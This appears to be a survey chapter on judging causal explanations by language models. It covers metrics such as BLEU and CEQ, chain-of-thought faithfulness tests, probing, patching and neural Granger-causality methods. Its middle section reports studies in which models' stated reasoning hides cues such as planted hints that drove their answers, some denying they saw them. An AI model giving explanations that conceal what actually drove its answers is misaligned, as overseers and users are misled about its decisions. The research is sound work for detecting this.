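A causal explanation is harder to mark than a yes/no prediction because there can be many valid answers instead of one. In one e-CARE question, a financial crisis leaves many people homeless and the suicide rate then rises. The human-written reference explanation is that homelessness greatly increases the likelihood of a suicide attempt. A model might instead write that people who lose their homes often lose contact with friends and can't get treatment for depression. This explanation shares almost no words with the reference, though many readers would find it more informative.

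The right level of detail is also a matter of taste. The reference explanation about homelessness comes close to restating the link in general terms, which is acceptable in e-CARE, but a WikiWhy rater might reject it. For the copper block, one reader may be satisfied with "copper conducts heat well", while another may want to know how electrons carry the heat.

Automatic scores often count the words that a model's explanation shares with a reference explanation. BLEU measures roughly how many of the words and short phrases in the model's text also appear in the reference. ROUGE measures roughly how much of the reference appears in the model's text. Du and colleagues compared both with human ratings on e-CARE and found correlations of 0.03 for BLEU and 0.02 for ROUGE, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

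Scoring explanations by word overlap can rank models in the opposite order from human raters. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, GPT-2 had a BLEU score of 32.0 and GPT-4 only 6.5, although raters accepted 20% of GPT-2's explanations and 85% of GPT-4's. GPT-2 had learned to imitate the style of the short reference explanations, whereas GPT-4 wrote longer ones with many words that weren't in the references. ROUGE penalises length less, but FLAN-T5, a model trained on e-CARE's explanations, still scored higher on it than GPT-4 (42.8 to 39.8). Raters accepted only 66% of FLAN-T5's explanations, and some of those they rejected merely repeated the events.

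Du and colleagues proposed a score that needs no reference, called *causal explanation quality* (CEQ). The idea is that a good explanation should make the causal link look stronger. For a cause *C*, an effect *E* and an explanation *X*,

CEQ = max[cs(*C* + *X*, *E*), cs(*C*, *E* + *X*)] − cs(*C*, *E*)

Here cs is the causal strength between two pieces of text, and the plus sign means joining two texts. The program measures the strength once with the explanation added to the cause and once with it added to the effect, then takes the higher value and subtracts the strength without the explanation.

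The strength between two texts is the sum of the strengths between their words, divided by the total number of words:

cs(*C*, *E*) = [1 / (*N*_C + *N*_E)] × Σ cs(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*)

where *wᵢ* runs over the words of the cause and *wⱼ* over those of the effect. The strength between two words comes from counts in a large collection of text:

cs(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*) = Count(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*) / [Count(*wᵢ*) × Count(*wⱼ*)^0.66]

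The top line is how often the two words occur together. The bottom line keeps very common words from scoring high just for being common.

CEQ had a correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings. That is better than BLEU or ROUGE, but CEQ still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. The reported significance level implies a sample of about 100 explanations, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.42.

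CEQ is a weak measure because it depends entirely on word counts. "Copper is a good thermal conductor" and "Copper is not a good thermal conductor" would get almost the same CEQ, since they differ by one very common word. The formula would also give a positive score to an explanation that only repeats the effect, which is GPT-3's typical failure in WikiWhy. Suppose the cause and the effect have four words each and the strengths between their words add up to 2.4, so that cs is 2.4 / 8 = 0.30. If each repeated word counts again, repeating the effect doubles the sum to 4.8 but raises the number of words only to 12. The strength then rises to 4.8 / 12 = 0.40, so the CEQ is at least 0.10.

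Ho and colleagues compared ideas instead of words. Their program splits the model's explanation and the reference into sentences and uses a language model to measure how similar each pair of sentences is. Pairs whose similarity is above a threshold count as matches, which the program uses to calculate precision, recall and F1. A stricter version also requires the matching ideas to be in the right order.

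Judging an explanation by its similarity to a reference seems sound. The three students' ratings of similarity and correctness had a correlation of 0.82, though this may be inflated because the same people made both judgements. The program was much worse than the students at measuring similarity, and its ordered F1 had a correlation of only 0.35 with their judgements. GPT-2 and the system that combined retrieval with GPT-3 had nearly the same F1 when order was ignored, 0.22 and 0.23, but raters accepted 10% of GPT-2's explanations and 38.7% of the other system's.

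An LLM could also do the marking, but it would probably be too lenient, because the larger models accepted many invalid explanations in CLEAR-3K. Zhao and colleagues point to methods that break a text into small claims and check each one separately. These would catch GPT-2's mistake about vitamin C, but not a statement that is true and irrelevant. For example, "The medulla oblongata regulates coughing" would pass a fact-check, but it wouldn't explain why the cerebellum coordinates movement.

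## Testing whether a written explanation reports the model's own reasoning

An LLM can correctly explain how collapsing houses kill people regardless of what led it to answer "yes", so its explanation may still be false as an account of why it gave that answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 over 100 trials which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged. If the stated reasons had determined the answer, GPT-3.5 should still have favored the 26-year-old. But it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

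Researchers cannot look up a network's actual reasoning, so they change something whose effect they can measure and check the explanation against that effect.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint that points to a particular answer:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
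4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

When a hint changes some of a model's answers, the admission rate is the share of those answers whose explanations mention the hint. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 pairs of events and the hint changes 40 answers. If the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention the hint, the admission rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 30 explanations may be convincing, but they leave out something that changed the answer.

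Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. For example, they attributed answers to authority figures or always put the correct answer in the same position in the worked examples. These changes shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. The questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that includes one on causal judgement, but the finding is about the collection as a whole, not that task specifically.

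Later studies turned to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings of models that denied seeing a hint they had used.

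Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, using six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the reasoning texts as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

Young also used a second procedure that searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining texts to three other LLMs. The table shows the admission rates for the five hints that consisted of added text.

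| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

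The two procedures' results differ most for the professor's view. The phrase search accepted any matching mention of that view, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. An explanation might mention the professor's opinion, include a plan to check it, and then give other grounds for the same answer. It is debatable whether that counts as an admission, and the choice changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh with one procedure and first with the other.

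DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but these results are not good evidence of progress since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more generous, and the model itself may have changed. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance.

By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an analyst who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

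Researchers have rarely used hint tests on ECI, but the tests would be easy to adapt. A researcher could add a cue word such as "sparking" to a sentence without adding a causal link between the two events. If the model's answer changed to "yes", the explanation should mention the word. The test would still miss the model's reliance on any cue that the researcher hadn't thought to add.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

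Another approach is to alter the reasoning text without changing the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

In the first experiment, the model answered from progressively longer parts of each chain of reasoning, starting with no sentences and adding one at a time until the chain was complete. If the model gives the same answer every time, the written reasoning probably didn't produce that answer.

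In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the explanation to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question states that 30% of people in an invented country own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the original model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on the altered sentence.

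The table summarises four of the tests. The first two columns of results are averages over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the text or inserted the mistake. A higher number means the answer changed more often.

| Test | Cutting | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
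| Questions on 57 academic subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Removing all the written reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's algebra answers but fewer than 10% of its answers on each of three science tests. Most of its science answers therefore did not depend on the written reasoning.

On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it often changed the answer, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it made right. The same could be true of causal predictions. In Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on EventStoryLine rose by less than a point when it reasoned first, but the reasoning may still have influenced its answers.

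Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Giving the model dots instead of the text did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from having more room to compute. The exact phrasing probably doesn't contain information that people can't see either, since rewording the text barely affected accuracy.

Larger models seemed to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that larger models can often get the answer without reasoning, and found that reasoning also mattered less on easier sums. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the result for model size came from a single family of models.

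For the Iranian villages, a researcher could replace "the houses fell on the residents" with "the residents were all in the fields" and see whether the model still answered "yes". If it did, the original sentence probably hadn't affected the answer. The explanation isn't necessarily false in that case, because the model might compute the answer in much the way the text describes without using the text. If the answer changed, the sentence had an effect, but the text could still omit other influences. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

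### Changing one fact in the question

Matton and colleagues test the facts that a question already contains, which they call concepts, rather than planting an artificial hint. An LLM lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one removed or changed. The model under test then answers each version 50 times, and the researchers compare two numbers for each concept.

The *real influence* is how much the distribution of answers changes. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) its probability after the change, the measure is

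*D* = Σ *P*′(*y*) ln[*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)]

If removing the flattened villages lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, *D* would be 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the probability stayed at 0.9, *D* would be zero. When a concept can be changed in several ways, the method averages the effects.

A concept's *stated influence* is the share of explanations that imply it affected the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between real and stated influence across concepts.

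One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She is alert when she reaches the hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose a long-term treatment. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for three of the concepts.

| Concept | Real influence | Stated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
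| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The model never gave the most influential concept as a reason in its explanations. The faithfulness score for all the concepts in this question was −0.27, although its 90% interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22. A doctor reading the explanations would still be misled about which facts most influenced the model.

Across 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. All three models are now old, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, did best both times, but the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance.

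The method can also find influences that researchers weren't looking for. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always answered that the evidence was too ambiguous to tell. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The evidence about competence was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth had contributed to the models' earlier refusals to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the models' explanations didn't mention.

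A weakness is the assumption that one concept can change while the others stay the same. If the Iranian earthquake is reduced to magnitude 3 but still flattens seven villages, the model's prediction may change because the report is strange. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, uses a graph of how the concepts affect one another. Changing one concept also changes those that depend on it, so a weaker earthquake could leave the villages standing. The measured effect of magnitude would then include the effect of the undamaged villages.

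### Probing and activation patching

All these tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal values can also look there for the information it uses.

*Probing* checks what information the network's vectors contain. A researcher runs many labelled sentences through the network, records a vector *h* from one layer for each sentence, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from *h*. A typical probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are learned, and converts the result into a probability. If the probe can distinguish causal from non-causal sentences it has never seen, the layer contains information that separates them, though the network may not use it.

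*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows that a pattern a probe can read in a model may not be what keeps a false answer in place. In the language model Minerva-7B, a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the pattern that the probe relied on restored the correct answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, but removing a different pattern, linked to the false answer, restored it in 11.

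*Activation patching* tests influence by copying internal values from one run of the network to another. It involves three runs:

- The clean run uses "Ten people died because seven villages were flattened".
- The corrupted run uses "Ten people died before seven villages were flattened".
- The patched run repeats the corrupted one, but with one internal component copied from the clean run.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.70 in the patched run. The patch has restored (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, or 75%, of the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score near 1 means the component is enough to transmit the information under study. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a finer version of patching that swaps only the part of a vector that a probe is meant to read. If that part represents a person's birth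 year, replacing the value for someone born in the 1920s with one for someone born in the 1980s should change the predicted decade.

A patch with no effect is harder to interpret, because networks often have several ways to compute the same answer. The patched component may normally contribute to the answer even if another component can replace it.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why control models matter too. They studied models, including Coconut, that reason in vectors instead of written sentences. When Coconut searched for a path through a graph, its vectors seemed to represent several routes and then only the right one. But a control model without Coconut's step-by-step feedback showed the same pattern, and removing Coconut's reasoning vectors barely changed its accuracy (97.8%, compared with 98.0%). On arithmetic, however, removing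 them reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Coconut therefore relied on the vectors for arithmetic, but finding readable patterns in them would not have been enough to show this.

### Few studies of causal questions

Researchers have seldom applied these tools to causal questions. In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-2 Small processes sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". Attention between the cause and effect phrases was concentrated in the first two or three of the model's 12 layers. They then replaced a place or object so that the sentence no longer made sense, and used patching to find which components responded to the change. The largest effects came from a few attention heads (the units that compute attention weights), mostly in the later layers.

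Lee and colleagues suggest that the network detects the grammar of a causal sentence first and its meaning later. The evidence about grammar is weaker because it comes from attention weights. The experiment also measured how GPT-2 predicts words, not how it decides whether one event caused another, so a component that responds to an absurd cause, such as an absurd reason for visiting a craft fair, may only be detecting an unlikely word.

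*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is closer to ECI. It asks a model whether A causes B and then whether B causes A, and compares the model's yes/no answers with a probe's reading of its internal state. It concludes that LLMs can encode the direction of causation even when their yes/no answers fail to express it. Because a probe alone could show only that the direction can be read from the internal state, the paper also copies a single number between the two prompts to test whether this flips the answer. If the finding holds for event pairs in news reports, some wrong answers may come from how models turn information into a verdict rather than from a lack of information.

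### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of networks' internals often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of claim and illustrate them with models that refuse harmful requests. Applied to a network that answers "yes" about the Iranian villages, the levels would be:

- *Observation*: a certain internal state tends to accompany "yes". A probe can show this, but not that the state produces the answer.
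- *Intervention*: changing that state changes how often the network answers "yes". Patching can show this for the sentences tested, but not that the state is the only mechanism or that the effect extends to other sentences.
- *Counterfactual*: for this particular sentence, the network would have answered "no" if the state had been different.

A user who asks why the network said "yes" about these villages wants a counterfactual answer. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without examples in which researchers control what changes. Such control is easier with a network than with an earthquake, because a researcher can run the same sentence again with one vector altered. The second run shows what the altered vector does, but it is harder to show that the vector represents only the collapse of the villages.

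Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which no analysis of the available texts can separate if the two always change together in those texts. The same problem arises when news reports mention earthquakes, collapsed buildings and deaths together. *Agentic Large Language Models* states that patching allows "definitive causal claims", but on this view these claims are definitive only about the effects of particular edits on particular prompts.

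### Incomplete but useful

An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any readable account of a network's computation has to leave most of it out, because the computation involves so many values at once. They gave hints to three small models, and when a model switched its answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the hint. But replacing those explanations with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it omitted the hint.

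They then separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present gives 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models.

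This is good evidence that such reasoning sometimes affects the decision, rather than always being added afterwards. But it doesn't help the reader much. If an expert's note leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument leads it to answer "no", the reader still won't know about the note.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of each answer. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its explanations would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A user who read one of that model's explanations would have a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. For hints in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference to the small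 models. The LLM that judged the explanations found only 31% of the real mentions, but the results of the other tests held when the researchers excluded every explanation containing words from the hint.

There is most reason to read a chain of thought when the model can't do the task without one. In the algebra problems, the model needed its intermediate results, so a wrong number in the text probably affected the answer. The text could help a reader find such errors even if it left out other influences on the answer.

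Causal predictions probably vary in the same way. When "flattening" and "killing" appear in a single sentence, a model can answer "yes" to whether they are causally linked without working through any steps. It is more likely to need written steps when the cause and the effect are paragraphs apart and several events connect them. If so, cutting the reasoning should change more answers for pairs in different sentences than for pairs in the same sentence. Researchers could test this on EventStoryLine.

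## Networks that infer causal links from numerical data

Some networks infer causes from numerical measurements rather than text, such as the activity of several brain regions over time. They output a graph in which an arrow from X to Y means that X causes Y. Researchers call this task *causal discovery*. Because there is no text to check the arrows against, researchers mostly test these networks on simulated data, where they have set the causal links themselves.

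### Does the past of X help to forecast Y?

A variable X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses the past of Y and of the other variables. The economist Clive Granger proposed this definition in 1969. For example, rainfall in the hills Granger-causes the level of a river if yesterday's rain improves a forecast of today's level that already uses the river's past levels.

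Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, use neural networks for the forecasts, because many real relationships aren't straight lines. Their simpler design, cMLP, works as follows:

1. It trains a separate network for each variable. The network receives the last few values of every variable and forecasts the next value of its own.
2. Training lowers the sum Σ(*x* − forecast)² + λ Σⱼ‖*W*ⱼ‖. The first part is the forecasting error. In the second part, *W*ⱼ contains all the weights that lead from variable *j* into the network, ‖*W*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises them.
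3. If the past of a variable saves less error than its weights cost in penalty, those weights shrink to exactly zero. cMLP draws an arrow from each variable that still has non-zero weights.

Training one model per variable takes much less computing than testing every pair of variables separately. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025), which uses a newer type of network, points out that testing pairs separately needs one model for each pair. For 100 variables, that would be 10,000 models instead of 100.

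The zeros faithfully explain why an arrow is missing, because the forecast can't depend on rainfall if all the weights from rainfall are zero. But rainfall can also have no effect when its weights are non-zero, because a network could pass rainfall to two internal units and then subtract one from the other. Tank and colleagues expect the penalty to discourage such arrangements.

The number of arrows also depends on λ. In one simulation, a λ of 0.01 produced some false arrows, while 0.037 gave the correct graph. Researchers can't choose λ this way with real data, because they don't know the correct graph.

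When Tank and colleagues applied their second design, cLSTM, to recordings of people exercising, it inferred causal links in both directions between the right and left knees. They consider this plausible because one knee leads the other in most movements. But the nervous system moves both knees, so each knee's motion may help to forecast the other's without causing much of it. The links could therefore correctly show which data the network uses in its forecasts but misrepresent what makes the knees move.

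### Attention, then shuffling

*Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nauta, Bucur and Seifert, 2019) presents a system called TCDF. It also trains one forecasting network per variable, but it multiplies each input series by an attention score that starts at 1 and changes during training. After training, TCDF sorts the scores, looks for a large gap between them, and keeps the variables with scores above the gap as possible causes.

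Attention scores alone are weak evidence, so TCDF also shuffles the values of each candidate cause across time and reruns the trained network. Suppose training reduced the forecasting error from 1.0 to 0.2, an improvement of 0.8. By default, TCDF accepts a candidate if no more than 80% of that improvement, or 0.64, remains after shuffling. If shuffling raises the error to 0.5, the remaining improvement is 0.5, so TCDF accepts the candidate. If the error rises only to 0.3, the remaining improvement is 0.7, so TCDF rejects it.

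TCDF also estimates the delay between cause and effect by following the largest weights back through the network's layers. If these weights lead from the output at time step 16 to the input at time step 10, the delay is six steps. The user gets the direction of each causal link, its delay and a test result.

Nauta and colleagues call the shuffling an intervention, but it changes only the network's input, not the world. Suppose an unmeasured variable affects X after one step and Y after four. X then helps predict Y three steps ahead, so shuffling X makes the forecast much worse. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that TCDF will wrongly report that X causes Y with a delay of three steps. If the two delays are equal, TCDF should find an instant effect in both directions, which it treats as a sign of a hidden common cause.

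TCDF may give a wrong result even when the common cause is measured. Nauta and colleagues expect shuffling X to do little harm to the forecast in that case, because the network can still use the common cause. But TCDF doesn't retrain the network after shuffling, so if the network had learned to rely partly on X, its forecast would get worse and TCDF could wrongly identify X as a cause.

### Coefficients that users can read

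Neither design is made to show whether a cause raises or lowers its effect. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, address this with GVAR, whose forecast is a sum of past values multiplied by coefficients:

forecast of *xₜ* = Σₖ Ψₖ(*xₜ₋ₖ*) *xₜ₋ₖ*

Here *xₜ₋ₖ* lists the values of all the variables *k* steps earlier, and Ψₖ is a table of coefficients that a neural network computes from those values. If the coefficient from rabbits to foxes is 0.3 and there were 50 rabbits, the rabbits added 15 to the forecast number of foxes. The coefficients can change over time, but training penalises large coefficients and sudden changes.

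To decide which coefficients are large enough to count as arrows in the causal graph, GVAR trains a second model on the same data in reverse time order. True arrows should then point the other way, so GVAR chooses the cut-off at which the two graphs agree best after the second graph's arrows are flipped. This method is mathematically justified for linear systems but is a rule of thumb for nonlinear ones.

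Marcinkevičs and Vogt compared GVAR with the other designs and with a linear forecast on three kinds of simulated data. For the weather model and the brain scans, the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. For the predator and prey populations, it gives balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on present links and its accuracy on absent links. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

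| Method | Chaotic weather model | Brain scans | Predators and prey: arrows | Positive effects | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| cMLP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| cLSTM | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| TCDF | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GVAR | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

GVAR's coefficients were much better than the other networks' weights at showing that prey increase predator numbers and predators reduce prey numbers. No method was best on every test. TCDF led on the brain scans but found no links between different species. cMLP ranked the possible links in the weather model very well but reported far too many of them. Its accuracy of 68% and balanced accuracy of 0.81 imply that it reported about 37% of the absent links as present.

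These scores are probably optimistic, because Marcinkevičs and Vogt chose each method's settings by comparing its output with the true graph. The results also depend on the set-up. On a similar weather simulation, Tank and colleagues had found that cLSTM performed slightly better than cMLP.

GVAR's explanation of a forecast is faithful in the sense that the listed contributions add up to the forecast, but how it divides them between variables can be arbitrary. For example, the number of rabbits that foxes eat depends on the product rabbits × foxes. GVAR could represent this by giving the foxes a coefficient that depends on the number of rabbits, or the rabbits a coefficient that depends on the number of foxes. Both produce the same forecast, but only the first includes an arrow from foxes to rabbits. GVAR got the signs of the effects almost entirely right in the simulation, though its formula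 doesn't guarantee this.

### Learning from simulated graphs

The forecasting networks start afresh with each dataset, as *Embracing the black box* (2024) notes. Another approach is to train one network on many simulated datasets and then apply it to new ones. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) describes how this works for one such network, CSIvA:

1. A program draws a random graph without loops.
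2. It generates a dataset from the graph, with each variable depending on its causes plus some noise.
3. CSIvA receives the dataset and outputs the graph as a table with a yes/no entry for each possible arrow. It fills in the entries one at a time, and the probability of each depends on the data and on the entries so far.
4. Training raises the probability of the true graph, and the process repeats with many other graphs.

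*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (2022) introduced CSIvA and reports that the network, trained only on synthetic data, clearly beat other methods on two well-known graphs, Asia and Sachs. The test data were more realistic than the training data, but they were also synthetic, sampled from the published graphs.

AVICI, from *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022), follows the same approach. Its designers argue that it is easier to build assumptions about a field into a simulator than into an inference method. They report that AVICI performs well on data unlike its training data, but offer no theoretical guarantee. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) takes AVICI's graph and estimates the function behind each effect, so a user can also ask what would happen if a variable changed. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal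 Discovery* (2026) is one example of work on time series.

A graph from CSIvA or AVICI explains less than GVAR's coefficients do. It shows which variables are causes, but it doesn't include a forecast to break down, and the reason for each arrow is spread across the network's weights and the simulations used to train it. The simulator also limits which answers are possible. According to *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (2024), training pushes AVICI towards graphs without loops. Rabbits and foxes affect each other in a loop, so AVICI would tend to leave out one of the two arrows.

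### One set of correlations, several graphs

When a text classifier decides whether one event caused another, it chooses between yes and no, and a reader can often check the answer against the text. But several causal graphs may fit the same numerical data equally well, and inspecting the data cannot show which one is correct.

Take three brain regions, A, B and C, each with an average activity of 0 and a variance of 1. In a chain, A → B → C, activity in A drives B and B drives C:

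- B = 0.8A + noise
- C = 0.5B + noise

With a common cause, A ← B → C, activity in B drives both of the others:

- A = 0.8B + noise
- C = 0.5B + noise

In both cases, the correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between A and C. In both cases, A and C also become independent once B is known, because 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the two graphs produce exactly the same data. The general reason is that the chain's probability can be rearranged into that of the common cause:

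*P*(*a*) *P*(*b* | *a*) *P*(*c* | *b*) = *P*(*b*) *P*(*a* | *b*) *P*(*c* | *b*)

When a surgeon stimulates A to raise it by 1, C rises by 0.4 on average if the chain is right, but doesn't change if B is the common cause. The reversed chain, C → B → A, also fits the data. A graph in which A and C both drive B and nothing else links them doesn't fit, because A and C would then be uncorrelated.

A network trained on simulated graphs would still output a probability for each arrow. Suppose the simulator generates the three equivalent graphs equally often and all three fit the data equally well. A perfectly trained network should give A → B a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three graphs contains that arrow, and B → A a probability of 2/3. If the simulator instead generated the chain A → B → C eight times out of ten, the probability of A → B would be 0.8. A user could easily mistake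 that 0.8 for strong evidence from the measurements, although it only reflects how often the simulator generated that chain.

An explanation of an arrow should therefore include the assumptions that rule out the other graphs. One such assumption is that causes come before their effects. *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) points out that time order can show which way an arrow should go, which makes causal links easier to infer from time series than from data with no time order. But this requires measurements frequent enough to detect the delay between cause and effect. If B affects A within a tenth of a second and a scanner records one image every two seconds, both changes appear in the same image.

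Another assumption is that the noise in a linear system is not normally distributed. Suppose X and the noise are each −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and Y is their sum. The best straight-line forecast of Y from X is X itself, which always misses by 1. The best straight-line forecast of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 but misses by 1 when Y is 0. The error is unrelated to the input only when forecasting Y from X, which suggests that X is the cause. If X and the noise were normally distributed, the error would be unrelated to the input in both directions, so it would not indicate which variable is the cause.

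The assumption that the data include every common cause is usually the hardest to defend. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head. A model in which chocolate produces laureates fits the data, and so does one in which national wealth raises both. Wealth isn't in the dataset, so an explanation that lists only the measured variables can't include it. AVICI's designers name settings with hidden common causes as a possible extension of their method.

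For the brain regions, a usable explanation might be: "A's past improves the forecast of C even when B's past is known. Concluding from this that A affects C requires assuming that no unmeasured region drives both." A neurologist could dispute that assumption without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Answers from the variable names

An LLM can also infer the direction of a causal link without any measurements. According to *CausalBN-Bench* (2024), researchers typically give the model two variable names and a little context, then ask which causes which. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish this use of names and descriptions from methods that analyse the data. The LLM's knowledge that altitude affects temperature, for example, comes from text, so errors in the user's temperature readings would not change its answer.

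Kıcıman and colleagues drew attention to this approach in 2023 by reporting high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of real variables. Zečević and colleagues replied that such results don't show an ability to infer causes. They conjecture that LLMs are "causal parrots", which answer causal questions correctly only when their training text contained the fact. They also object to the benchmark, whose creators don't guarantee that every label is right. One pair, the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk in that week, is an odd test of causal understanding.

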